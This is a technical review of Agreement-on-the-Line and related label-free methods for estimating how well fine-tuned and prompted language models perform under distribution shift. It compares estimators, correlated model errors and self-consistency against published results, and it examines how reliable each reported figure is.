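Any conclusion about moving the base model depends on how far fine-tuning changed its weights, and for MNLI this is uncertain. The main text of *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* gives a learning rate of at most 10⁻⁶ for fully fine-tuned language models. The appendix repeats that the rate was small, but its settings for full fine-tuning on MNLI are far higher:

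| Base model | Random heads and data ordering | Data subsetting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Medium | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻³ |
| OPT-125M | 1 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻² |

These rates are 500 to 10,000 times the limit in the main text. All of them come with a batch size of 128 and at most 10 epochs. MNLI has 392,702 training pairs, so 10 epochs take about 30,700 steps. By the same rough calculation as for question answering, a weight in OPT-125M could move by up to

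30,700 × 10⁻³ ≈ 31

over the whole of training, compared with about 0.03 at a rate of 10⁻⁶. Few weights would come near either limit, but the first would allow training to replace the pretrained weights entirely.

If the listed learning rates are correct, the experiment did not involve light fine-tuning. Learning rates this high usually destroy much of what a language model learned in pretraining when applied to all its weights. The result would then be weak evidence about lightly fine-tuned copies. It would also fit poorly with the idea that heavy training makes the source of diversity unimportant, because the errors were high and random heads still had a small advantage.

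A more likely explanation is that the appendix lists the settings for linear probing under the wrong heading. Learning rates between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² are ordinary for training only a head, and the CLIP probes used rates from 5 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹, although with a different optimiser. The appendix gives MNLI settings only for the two models that Saxena and colleagues probed, and it has no separate list of settings for the language-model probes. If this guess is right, the fully fine-tuned OPT-125M models probably stayed close to their base model, but their learning rate and number of epochs are unknown.

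The same guess may partly explain why subsetting did so well for the GPT2-Medium probes. Their listed learning rate is ten times as high, which fully compensates for the smaller sample. The question-answering settings for GPT2-Medium did not fully compensate, and subsetting was the worst of the three sources there. The tasks and the kind of training also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. Testing the guess would require running the three sources on MNLI with several learning rates, separately for probes and fully fine-tuned models.

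## Language models fine-tuned from different base models

A team that needs varied models can also fine-tune several different base models. GPT2 and OPT have different pretraining data, so fine-tuned copies of the two should share fewer mistakes than copies of GPT2 alone. The team may not have to do the fine-tuning itself, because sites such as Hugging Face host many models already fine-tuned for common tasks. Unlike with a single base model, the risk is that the models follow different accuracy lines or agree too little on shifted data.

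### Effective robustness

Effective robustness is how much better a model does on OOD data than the accuracy line of ordinary models predicts from its ID accuracy. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) fit this line to fully fine-tuned models in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*.

Differences in effective robustness are a problem for ALine because it fits one line to all models. Suppose half of a team's models follow the line from the earlier example, with a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.3, and the other half come from a more robust base model and follow a line with the same slope and an intercept of 0. At 85% ID accuracy, their OOD accuracies are 70% and 80%. If the agreement line falls midway between the two lines, ALine-S estimates 75% for both, which is five points too high for the first half and five points too low for the second.

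Image models do differ in this way. Saxena and colleagues cite earlier work in which linear probes on four image models with different pretraining (CLIP, EfficientNet, ViT and BYOL) followed different trends.

Even if all the models share an accuracy line, their agreement could also fall off it. In the Gaussian example of two classifiers with 85% ID accuracy, a similarity score of 0 gave an OOD agreement of 61%, below the 65% needed to match the accuracy line. Models fine-tuned from unrelated base models might be that dissimilar. Two sizes of GPT2 might also agree much more often than GPT2 and Llama do, and the agreement points would then scatter instead of forming a line.

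### Eleven base models on one line

Saxena and colleagues tested this with eleven base models:

| Family | Base models | Year | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | GPT2, Medium, Large, XL | 2019 | Full |
| GPT-Neo | GPT-Neo-135M | 2021 | Full |
| OPT | 125M, 350M, 1.3B | 2022 | Full |
| Llama | Llama2-7B, Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-7B | 2023 | LoRA |

"Agreement-on-the-Line for Fine-Tuned Language and Foundation Models" fine-tuned language models from different base models on SQuAD for extractive question answering and on MNLI for text classification. On each distribution shift, the models fell on a single line when out-of-distribution accuracy was plotted against in-distribution accuracy. Agreement between pairs of models, including pairs from different base models, also fell on a line, and its slope and intercept closely matched those of the accuracy line.

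Saxena and colleagues repeated the test for generative question answering, using only the GPT and OPT families. The lines matched on all four SQuAD-Shifts sets and on a translated English–Spanish test set from the multilingual MLQA collection. For both kinds of question answering, they show the match in plots but don't report slopes or R² values, so the best numerical evidence is the estimation error reported below.

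The eleven base models come from only four independent families, since Saxena and colleagues describe Alpaca and Vicuna as instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2. One of the families has a single small member. A match across four families is still harder to achieve than a match across copies of one model.

The shared accuracy line surprised Saxena and colleagues because it conflicts with the common view that pretraining data determines effective robustness. They suspect that text corpora resemble each other more than image corpora do. The data sources they list include books, news, Reddit posts and the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by measuring the overlap between corpora. If it is right, a base model with unusual pretraining might not fall on the shared line, such as one trained mainly on code or on a single language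 other than English.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of mixing base models, because the models in the estimation test had different random heads as well. With ALine-D, the mixed set had an error of 3.61% on Amazon reviews, compared with 6.34% for copies of GPT2-Medium with random heads and 6.54% for copies of OPT-125M. On SNLI, the error was 2.90%, compared with 11.70% for fully fine-tuned OPT-125M. Different base models probably contributed to the improvement, but it could also come partly from the mixed set's larger and probably more accurate models, which lower any relative error, and from its wider range of accuracies, which makes a line easier to fit.

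### Independent evidence on the accuracy line

Awadalla and colleagues ran a larger test of whether language models share an accuracy line. They evaluated more than 350 question-answering models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, using SQuAD as the ID data and 15 other datasets as OOD data. These included the four SQuAD-Shifts sets, medical articles, school science textbooks and film plots.

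Models fine-tuned with a span head followed one trend regardless of architecture. BERT-style models that read text in both directions, GPT-style models that read from left to right, and models that combine the two designs were equally robust. LoRA and other methods that train few weights made no noticeable difference, and neither did two training methods designed to improve robustness. Among BERT and GPT-2 models, size was not strongly related to effective robustness.

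Awadalla and colleagues note that their architectures did not share a pretraining corpus, so they cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of data. This matters less to a team that mixes base models, since its models will differ in both respects anyway. The result supports the finding by Saxena and colleagues that fine-tuned language models share an accuracy line, but not their finding about agreement, which Awadalla and colleagues did not measure.

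Some models lay above the shared trend, including those that answered from a prompt without any training on the task, those that saw a few worked examples in the prompt, and those that learned from a few examples to write the answer as text instead of marking a span. The best fine-tuned model and the best model with worked examples in its prompt scored about the same on the OOD data, although the fine-tuned model scored more than ten points higher on SQuAD. For GPT models that learned to write their answers, effective robustness fell as the number of training examples rose from 16 to 1,024.

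A team should therefore not put all question-answering models into one set. Extractive models, generative models and models trained on a few examples can have different accuracy lines, and a single agreement line can't match all of them. Saxena and colleagues kept their extractive and generative models separate, so their results don't conflict with this.

The trend also varied between datasets. On SearchQA, which pairs questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with text from Google search, higher SQuAD scores came with smaller gains than on other datasets. On DROP, whose questions often require counting or arithmetic, the trend bent upwards at a SQuAD score of about 70, so a straight line fitted to weaker models would underestimate the best models' scores.

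### Estimators based on confidence

Most alternatives to ALine use a model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. They need only one model, so they take less compute than ALine, which needs at least three. Saxena and colleagues compared ALine with naive agreement and three confidence-based methods.

Average confidence is the simplest estimate of OOD accuracy. If a model were perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gave with 80% confidence would be correct, so its average confidence on OOD data would equal its accuracy there.

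DOC-Feat (from "difference of confidences") estimates OOD accuracy as the ID accuracy minus the drop in average confidence from ID to OOD data. This allows for a model that is always somewhat overconfident.

Baek and colleagues also compared ALine with average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates OOD accuracy as the share of OOD answers whose confidence is above a threshold set on ID data.

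Suppose a model has 80% ID accuracy, and its average confidence is 88% on ID data and 79% on OOD data. The estimate of OOD accuracy from average confidence is 79%, which suggests the shift barely lowers accuracy. DOC-Feat gives 80 − (88 − 79) = 71%. For ATC, if 80% of the ID answers and 72% of the OOD answers have a confidence above 0.75, the estimate is 72%.

DOC-Feat corrects average confidence in the same way that ALine corrects naive agreement, by measuring how far the estimate is from accuracy on ID data and adjusting for that gap on OOD data.

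Saxena and colleagues ran the confidence methods with and without temperature scaling, which rescales a model's raw scores so that its confidence better matches its accuracy on ID data. They reported whichever error was lower. This favours the confidence methods, because a team without OOD labels could not tell which version was better.

The other detail puts the confidence methods at a disadvantage on question answering. They estimate exact match, because confidence has no simple equivalent for F1, while ALine estimates F1. An exact-match score is never higher than the F1 score for the same answers, so the same error in points gives a higher MAPE. Saxena and colleagues point out that ALine can also estimate exact match, but they don't report its error on that score.

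### How the estimators compare

The table gives the MAPE for the language shifts, all with fine-tuned GPT, OPT and Llama models.

| OOD data | ALine-D | ALine-S | Naive agreement | Average confidence | DOC-Feat | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 3.61% | 3.48% | 26.56% | 30.94% | 9.18% | 19.06% |
| Amazon | 3.61% | 4.93% | 26.46% | 34.93% | 7.31% | 24.35% |
| New York Times | 1.64% | 1.75% | 23.46% | 25.96% | 2.80% | 4.01% |
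| New Wikipedia | 6.33% | 6.58% | 25.24% | 25.96% | 7.50% | 5.18% |
| MNLI-Mismatched | 0.55% | 0.41% | 0.55% | 0.63% | 0.51% | 12.00% |
| SNLI | 2.90% | 2.10% | 2.50% | 3.80% | 8.40% | 6.30% |

On images, one of the two ALine versions had the lowest error in eight of ten comparisons. ATC had the lowest error on ImageNetV2, and DOC-Feat had the lowest on the corrupted images of ImageNetC. All the image models were linear probes on CLIP, so these comparisons don't cover mixed base models. They also exclude shifts with a weak agreement line, on which ATC generally did better.

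ALine did best on Reddit and Amazon, where the models lost the most accuracy. An error of 3.61% at a true F1 of 60 is about two points, which is good enough to inform a release decision.

ALine's lead over the other methods is smaller than *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* suggests. According to the text, the next best confidence method has an error up to 20% higher on question answering. That figure matches ATC on Amazon reviews (24.35% against 3.61% for ALine-D), but the next best confidence method there is DOC-Feat, at 7.31%, only 3.7 percentage points worse than ALine-D. On Reddit, DOC-Feat is 5.6 points worse. ALine's error is still about half of DOC-Feat's or less on these two datasets, but some of that difference may come from scoring DOC-Feat on exact match.

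New Wikipedia is an exception. ATC had the lowest error there, and ALine did worse than on any other language shift. Models also lose the least on this set. Miller, Krauth and colleagues measured an average loss of 1.5 points, so for a model that scores 85 on SQuAD, assuming no loss would give an error of about 2%, far below ALine-D's 6.33%. The fine-tuned models may have lost more than that, but ALine was probably still less accurate than assuming no loss.

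The same calculation gives an error of about 5% on the New York Times, 20% on Reddit and 26% on Amazon. ATC's errors are close to these figures, so it may have detected little of the drop in accuracy, although its exact-match scores are not strictly comparable with F1 losses.

For text classification, the choice of method hardly matters. On MNLI-Mismatched, every method except ATC has an error of about half a percent, as expected when accuracy barely changes. On SNLI, naive agreement (2.50%), which just measures how often models agree, does slightly better than ALine-D (2.90%), which fits a line, and average confidence (3.80%) is only slightly worse. At a true accuracy of 70%, the gap between average confidence and ALine-S is 1.2 accuracy points.

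Naive agreement is off by 23% to 27% on all four question-answering sets, including New Wikipedia, where the shift is tiny. The shift therefore can't be the main cause of the error. The error more likely comes from a constant gap between agreement and accuracy, which ALine corrects for. The gap may arise because only accuracy counts a match with any of several human answers as correct.

Naive agreement may still be useful for ranking models, even when it is a poor estimate of their accuracy. Yu and colleagues found that agreement ranked image models well on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and on the cell images of RxRx1. Its rank correlations with true accuracy were 0.926 and 0.979. The models were badly calibrated on both sets, so agreement can rank models without good calibration.

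Average confidence is also off by a constant amount of at least 26% on question answering, possibly because several spans can be correct for the same question. If a model divides its probability between "bit noisy" and "a bit noisy", its confidence in either is low, but the usual exact-match score accepts both because it ignores articles. Average confidence would then be too low on any data. DOC-Feat cancels this kind of error, which is consistent with its much better results.

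Average confidence has the same error (25.96%) on the New York Times and New Wikipedia, and ALine-D has the same error (3.61%) on Reddit and Amazon. These could be coincidences or copying mistakes. ATC's 12% error on MNLI-Mismatched is strange, since its threshold should give nearly the right answer when the new data resemble the old. The error may come from a problem in how the method was applied to these models, and it makes ATC's text classification results hard to trust.

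### ProjNorm

Saxena and colleagues also compared ALine with ProjNorm, which works without confidence or agreement. ProjNorm labels the OOD data with the model's own answers and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base model on those labels. It then measures how far the resulting weights are from those of a reference model trained on ID data. A large distance suggests a high OOD error. The result is a score and not an accuracy, so Saxena and colleagues compared the methods by the correlation between their outputs and true OOD performance:

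| Method | Amazon | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| ALine-D | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| ProjNorm | 0.64 | 0.79 |

ALine-D clearly has the highest correlation, but correlation doesn't test whether its line is right. When accuracy falls on a line, any method that gives higher estimates to models with higher ID scores will produce a high correlation. ID scores alone would do well. For the SQuAD models of Miller, Krauth and colleagues, the R² between ID and OOD scores was 0.89 on Amazon and 0.90 on Reddit, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.94 and 0.95. An agreement line with the wrong slope could also reach a correlation of 0.98. The MAPE values are much better evidence that ALine's estimates are accurate.

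### Are current base models different enough?

The base models in the mixed set date from 2019 to 2023. There appears to be no published replication with base models from 2025 or 2026, and the closest recent work does not test whether the agreement line matches the accuracy line. Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evaluation of Capability Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, used ten datasets to compare 12 methods for estimating performance from unlabelled data, and their own methods based on model uncertainty had the lowest errors. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) fine-tuned language models on MNLI and SNLI, treated the relation between ID and OOD performance as known, and removed its effect before comparing models.

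Newer models could behave differently because their mistakes have become more alike. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, all to multiple-choice questions. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
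|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same developer made more similar mistakes, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for these factors. On HELM, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with an average model on about 5.5 percentage points more of their shared errors, whereas having the same developer added only 2.2 points. Some pairs agreed on almost all their shared errors despite having no publicly known connection. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

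Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. They compared models of similar accuracy from different developers, so the similarity could not come from one company reusing its own models. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

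Chance agreement is how often two models would be expected to agree, given their accuracies, if their mistakes were unrelated. CAPA uses the probabilities that models assign to each option, but it can also be computed from their chosen answers. If two models are each 80% accurate on questions with four options, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3 = 65.3%. If they agree on 80% of the questions, CAPA is (0.800 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.42.

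Suppose a shift lowers the accuracy of both models in this example from 80% to 60%. For the lines to match, their agreement must also fall from 80% to 60%. Chance agreement is now 0.6² + 0.4²/3 = 41.3%, so CAPA has to fall from 0.42 to 0.32. If it stays at 0.42, agreement falls only to 66%, and ALine overestimates the models' accuracy by six points. If the models' mistakes become more alike under the shift, the overestimate is larger.

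Neither Kim and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues compared ID with OOD data, so they don't show that the lines separate for newer models. Both also studied models as they appear on leaderboards, without fine-tuning them all on one task. Models also normally become somewhat more similar as they become more accurate, as in the Gaussian theory of Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter, and this doesn't by itself stop the lines from matching. But the leaderboard results show that choosing models from different developers no longer guarantees unrelated mistakes.

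Studies from 2026 suggest that the problem persists on specialised tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice legal questions, and the models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three language models classify why students struggled in maths tutoring conversations. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.76 to 0.78 among the models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 between the models and the human consensus.

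These findings are a bigger problem for naive agreement than for ALine, which corrects for a constant gap between agreement and accuracy. Agreement can still follow accuracy closely when models share many mistakes, as *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) found for three current models without fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.94 across eight settings). ALine depends on the gap staying predictable when the data change, and nobody seems to have measured whether it does for current base models.

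The missing experiment is to fine-tune recent base models from several developers on one task, with random heads, and compare the agreement and accuracy lines on labelled OOD data. It would need newer test sets than SQuAD-Shifts or SNLI, because recent models may have been pretrained on those questions and answers. Until someone runs it, a team can at least plot agreement within each model family separately from agreement between families. If the two groups of points follow different lines, it is not safe to base an estimate on a single line through both.

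## Language models used without fine-tuning

Many teams use a language model without fine-tuning it, describing the task in a prompt instead. A team with several such models can still measure how often they agree on new data, but it is much less clear than with fine-tuned models that their agreement falls on a useful line.

### Checkpoints of OLMo 7B

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* includes one test without fine-tuning, on OLMo 7B, an open language model whose developers released checkpoints from many points during pretraining. Saxena and colleagues evaluated these checkpoints zero-shot, with no training on the task and no worked examples. The scores are F1, so the task was presumably question answering. ID and OOD F1 had only a weak linear relation across checkpoints, as did ID and OOD agreement between checkpoints.

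ALine therefore has no linear trend on which to base its estimate. It can still fit a line through the scattered points, but Saxena and colleagues warn that it does not reliably predict performance in this setting. A team can detect the scatter without labels, unlike the problem with the near-diagonal line that data ordering produces.

Saxena and colleagues conclude that effective robustness varies widely during pretraining. Two checkpoints with the same ID score can have quite different OOD scores, so no single line describes them all. Using models from one training run can't fully explain this, since Baek and colleagues got a matching line from the checkpoints of a single ResNet18. But that network trained on its ID task, CIFAR-10, throughout, while OLMo was learning to predict text in general.

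This is thin evidence. The text doesn't report the R², the prompt, the number of checkpoints or how widely the scores were spread. R² depends on this spread. Suppose the OOD scores scatter around a true line with a standard deviation of 0.05 on the probit scale. If the line itself spreads the scores with a standard deviation of 0.30, R² is 0.97, but if that spread is only 0.05, R² is 0.50. Saxena and colleagues had less control over the range of scores here than in their fine-tuning runs, so a narrow range could explain part of the weak relation.

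A team would rarely use half-trained checkpoints of one model. It would compare finished models, probably from several developers, and the OLMo test doesn't cover that case.

### What a shared task may add

Fine-tuning determines which data are in-distribution (ID). A model fine-tuned on SQuAD has been trained on thousands of questions about Wikipedia, so Wikipedia text is closer to its training data than Amazon reviews are. A prompted model has been fine-tuned on neither, so which source is closer to its training data depends on its pretraining text and may change as pretraining continues.

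Fine-tuning also teaches every copy to answer in the same format. The correct answer to a SQuAD question about what causes precipitation to fall is "gravity", but a prompted model might write "It falls because of gravity". This answer is right, but its precision is 1/5 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is only 0.33. If a checkpoint writes short phrases for Wikipedia passages and full sentences for Reddit posts, its F1 falls under the shift even if it understands both equally well. Agreement has the same problem, because the F1 overlap between one checkpoint's "gravity" and another's full sentence is also only 0.33.

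Saxena and colleagues tested neither explanation. A simple way to check the second would be to add worked examples to the prompt, which fix the format without changing the model, and see whether the points move closer to a line.

Little shared training may be needed, since ten labelled images per class were enough for the CLIP probes with random heads. But those probes shared frozen features from a finished model, and the OLMo checkpoints did not.

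Even if prompted models followed a line of their own, it might differ from the line for fine-tuned models, because the prompted models that Awadalla and colleagues tested lay above the fine-tuned trend.

### How often equally accurate models disagree

Without a linear trend from ID to OOD data, a team has only the models' agreement on the new data. Several recent studies measure this agreement for language models used without fine-tuning. They use one dataset at a time and don't compare ID with OOD agreement, so they don't test agreement-on-the-line. However, they show that agreement can be far from accuracy, so treating agreement as a direct estimate of accuracy is risky.

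*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models' answers on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 multiple-choice questions from 14 disciplines, and GPQA, which has 448 expert-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The prompts were fixed and the models generated answers without random sampling, so the differences between their answers don't come from chance in a single run.

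| Models compared | Disagreement, MMLU-Pro | Disagreement, GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 16–76% | 17–70% |
| Pairs with similar accuracy | 16–66% | 17–65% |
| Models above 60% accuracy | 16–38% | 17–32% |

Naive agreement would give poor estimates here. Among models above 60% on MMLU-Pro, its estimates would range from 62% to 84%, depending on which two models the team compared. The range for all pairs with similar accuracy is less informative because it mixes strong pairs with weak ones, and weak models have more room to disagree.

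Yang and Wang stress how much the models differ, but their results also suggest that the models share many mistakes. Two models that are each 70% accurate on four-option questions would disagree on 48% of them if their mistakes were unrelated. The strongest models disagreed on at most 32% of GPQA questions. Kim and colleagues likewise found correlated errors on public leaderboards.

In the same study, eight language models scored pupils' essays from a trial of a literacy programme, in place of the original human graders. The programme's estimated effect was between 0.19 and 0.35 with the models' scores, compared with 0.44 with the human scores. If the human scores are right, all eight models' scores led to underestimates of the effect, and comparing the models with one another would not have revealed the error.

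### Almost the right ranking, but accuracy too high

In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) tested how well agreement between models can estimate each model's accuracy without labels. They used nine instruction-tuned models with at most 3 billion parameters, including five Qwen2.5 models, a small OLMo 2 and IBM's Granite. The relevant test has 1,440 four-option multiple-choice questions: 600 from ARC-Challenge (school science), 600 from HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a text) and 240 from six subjects of MMLU, a general knowledge test. They split the questions in half in ten different ways. Each time, the estimators received the models' answers to one half without the labels, and the researchers compared the estimates with the true accuracies on that half.

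Both estimators come from Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*. The first, OW-L, assumes that models make unrelated mistakes and that every wrong option is equally likely. If models 1 and 2 have accuracies x₁ and x₂ and each question has K options, their agreement should then equal the chance agreement in CAPA:

x₁x₂ + (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)/(K − 1)

OW-L measures how often each model gives each answer when another model gives a particular one, then estimates the accuracies that best explain these frequencies.

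The second, OW-I, first picks an answer to each question with Inverse Surprising Popularity, a voting rule that uses the correlations between the models' answers. It then estimates each model's accuracy as the rate at which the model agrees with these answers.

| Estimator | Spearman correlation with true accuracy | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| OW-L | 0.97 | 14 points |
| OW-I | 0.97 | 10 points |

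A Spearman correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical. With nine models, swapping two neighbours gives 0.98 and two such swaps give 0.97, so the rankings were almost perfect. But both methods overestimated the accuracy of all nine models. OW-L's relative error averaged 23%, which would put a model with 60% accuracy at 74%.

The models were also fairly easy to rank, because their true accuracies on these questions ranged from about 26%, close to guessing, to 77%, and most models next to each other in the ranking were several points apart. The ranking would probably be less reliable for models of nearly equal quality.

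Rozza and colleagues don't analyse why the estimates are too high, but the likely reason is that the models share mistakes. Suppose two models are each 60% accurate. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 36% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on about 5%, so they would agree on 41%. In practice, some questions are easy for both models and others are hard for both. Suppose both are right on 45% of the questions and both are wrong on 25%, including 11% where they choose the same wrong option. They then agree on 56%. Under OW-L's assumptions, two equally accurate models would have to be 73% accurate to agree that often, so the estimate is 13 points too high.

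The 44% is realistic. When two of the nine models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42.0% of the time if they shared a pretraining lineage and 43.9% if they didn't, so choosing models from different families did not reduce shared errors in this group. Both rates were more than ten points above what unrelated errors would produce. In the invented example, though, most of the overestimate comes from the same questions being easy or hard for the models, and that part would remain even if they chose different wrong options.

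OW-I has a related weakness. The answers it treats as correct were right only 68.9% of the time, and a model gets credit for every mistake it shares with them.

Overestimates matter less when the aim is to combine models. Rozza and colleagues' method, the jury, also infers each model's reliability from unlabelled answers, then gives more reliable models more weight in a joint answer. On a set of 1,560 questions that also included school maths problems, it scored 76.9%, compared with 76.2% for weights based on labels and 75.0% for the best single model. Its confidence was far too high, averaging 99.1%.

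The jury also shows how much an estimate from agreement alone depends on its assumptions. When each model gave a single answer, the equations had a second solution that fitted the unlabelled answers better than the one the researchers used. In that solution, the strongest models are the unreliable ones, and the joint answers are right only about 9% of the time. The researchers avoided it by starting the search for a solution with every model's reliability set to 0.6.

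### Agreement among repeated answers

A team with only one model can measure agreement by asking it the same question many times. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) studied how well this agreement tracks correctness. In the main experiment, 53 members of a graduate computer science course collected 265,000 answers from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 50 for each question and setting. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, a maths competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The study measured self-consistency as the share of the 50 answers that matched the most common one.

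Questions with higher self-consistency were more often answered correctly in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but the relation was weak, with Spearman correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. The largest model had the weakest relation on GPQA:

| Model on GPQA Diamond | Average self-consistency | Most common answer correct | Questions with self-consistency of at least 80% | Share of those answered wrongly |
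|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 79% | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 77% | 48% |

On the same questions, GPT-4.1 was more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate. The other two rows are based on partly different questions, so small differences between them mean little.

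Part of this consistency comes from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer fell from 50% to 29%. The model gave the same answer in every order for only 35% of the questions. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini both chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. A shared preference for certain letters makes two models agree more often without making them more accurate.

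In a smaller comparison, Ding tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and gave the same wrong answer to 10 of them (67%), about twice the 31% expected by chance given how often each model chose each wrong option. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a similar result, with the same wrong answer to 10 of the 14 questions they both missed. For GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7, the figure was 6 of 12, which could be chance. There were six questions that all four models got wrong, though Ding notes that a few GPQA questions may have the wrong answer key.

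A model's answers can agree on a wrong option without a shared bias. When the answers are spread over a few options, one option has to be the most common, so some agreement arises even if the model is guessing. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found that this effect accounts for essentially all agreement on wrong answers in the open-weight models it tested, including on questions where their accuracy was similar to GPT-4.1's.

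Ding's results on two benchmarks also give a rough idea of how much the gap between agreement and accuracy can change with the data. For GPT-4.1, average self-consistency was 41 points above accuracy on GPQA (89% against 48%) and 29 points above it on AIME (46% against 17%). Subtracting the GPQA gap from self-consistency on AIME would give an estimated accuracy of 5% instead of 17%. However, GPQA's science questions and AIME's competition maths are different tasks, and the gap might change much less when only the source of the text changes, such as from Wikipedia to product reviews. Ding also measured self-consistency, whereas ALine uses agreement between two models. A direct test would have to give a set of finished models the same prompt on labelled ID and OOD data for one task, then fit the accuracy and agreement lines.

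## Shifts on which the estimate fails

A team using ALine trusts the estimate only if the agreement points lie close to a straight line, which it can check without OOD labels. Saxena and colleagues required an R² above 0.95 and excluded the other shifts from their main comparison of estimators, so ALine's low errors there come only from shifts that passed the check.

The appendix gives the cut-off as a "correlation coefficient" of 0.95, which would correspond to an R² of about 0.90. But two of the excluded shifts have an R² of 0.93, so the 0.95 must apply to R² itself.

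### The excluded shifts

Saxena and colleagues report the results for the twelve excluded shifts separately. All twelve are image shifts, and ten are artificial noise or blur. The errors below are mean absolute percentage errors (MAPE).

| Shift | Agreement R² | ALine-D | ALine-S | Naive agreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10C, Gaussian noise | 0.85 | 65.59% | 56.67% | 41.85% | 42.77% |
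| CIFAR10C, glass blur | 0.89 | 44.24% | 44.97% | 31.24% | 33.58% |
| CIFAR10C, shot noise | 0.89 | 45.02% | 37.60% | 27.70% | 28.25% |
| CIFAR10C, speckle noise | 0.90 | 36.67% | 30.13% | 23.45% | 22.72% |
| CIFAR100C, Gaussian noise | 0.93 | 34.98% | 32.21% | 28.88% | 21.18% |
| CIFAR100C, glass blur | 0.93 | 66.03% | 63.45% | 42.41% | 25.47% |
| ImageNetC, Gaussian noise | 0.89 | 50.10% | 47.26% | 73.47% | 13.21% |
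| ImageNetC, glass blur | 0.87 | 74.20% | 71.84% | 100.32% | 15.97% |
| ImageNetC, impulse noise | 0.88 | 62.86% | 59.68% | 87.83% | 16.54% |
| ImageNetC, shot noise | 0.88 | 53.89% | 51.12% | 78.37% | 14.66% |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.85 | 22.05% | 25.29% | 46.42% | 37.25% |
| Tissue images (Camelyon17) | 0.59 | 10.14% | 6.44% | 13.26% | 6.46% |

ALine-D's errors on the ten corruptions range from 35% to 74%. These errors are relative to the true accuracy, so an error of 65.59% for a model that is 40% accurate is about 26 percentage points. ATC, which uses a confidence threshold, beat ALine-D on every shift except iWildCam.

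Which method looks best on corrupted images depends on the filter. The next table adds the excluded corruptions back into the averages, assuming each set has 19 corruptions. The last column uses ALine-D where the check passes and ATC where it fails.

| Set | ALine-D, passing shifts | ATC, passing shifts | ALine-D, all shifts | ATC, all shifts | ALine-D or ATC, by the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
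| CIFAR10C | 5.4% | 6.9% | 14.4% | 12.1% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR100C | 7.2% | 8.2% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| ImageNetC | 15.0% | 15.9% | 24.6% | 15.7% | 15.0% |

ALine-D is slightly ahead on the shifts that pass the check, but ATC is ahead on all three sets when the failing shifts are included. The filter is still fair, because a team can apply it without labels. Switching to ATC when the check fails gives the lowest average in every row, though this rule was fitted to the same results used to judge it. These corruptions are also all image shifts, and on question answering ATC was much worse than ALine on Reddit and Amazon.

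### What R² does not measure

R² separates the shifts roughly, but it is a poor guide to the size of the error. Camelyon17 has by far the lowest R² in the table and the smallest error, while glass blur on CIFAR100C has one of the highest R² values and an error of 66%. Camelyon17 probably has a narrow spread of scores, which lowers R². If all the models have similar OOD accuracy, a line through the middle of the points is close to every model, however low the R². This would also explain why every method did fairly well on Camelyon17, including average confidence, which had an error of 8.76%.

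The error can also be large on shifts that pass the check. ALine-D was off by 13% to 18% on the four OfficeHome styles and by 14% on satellite images, all of which passed.

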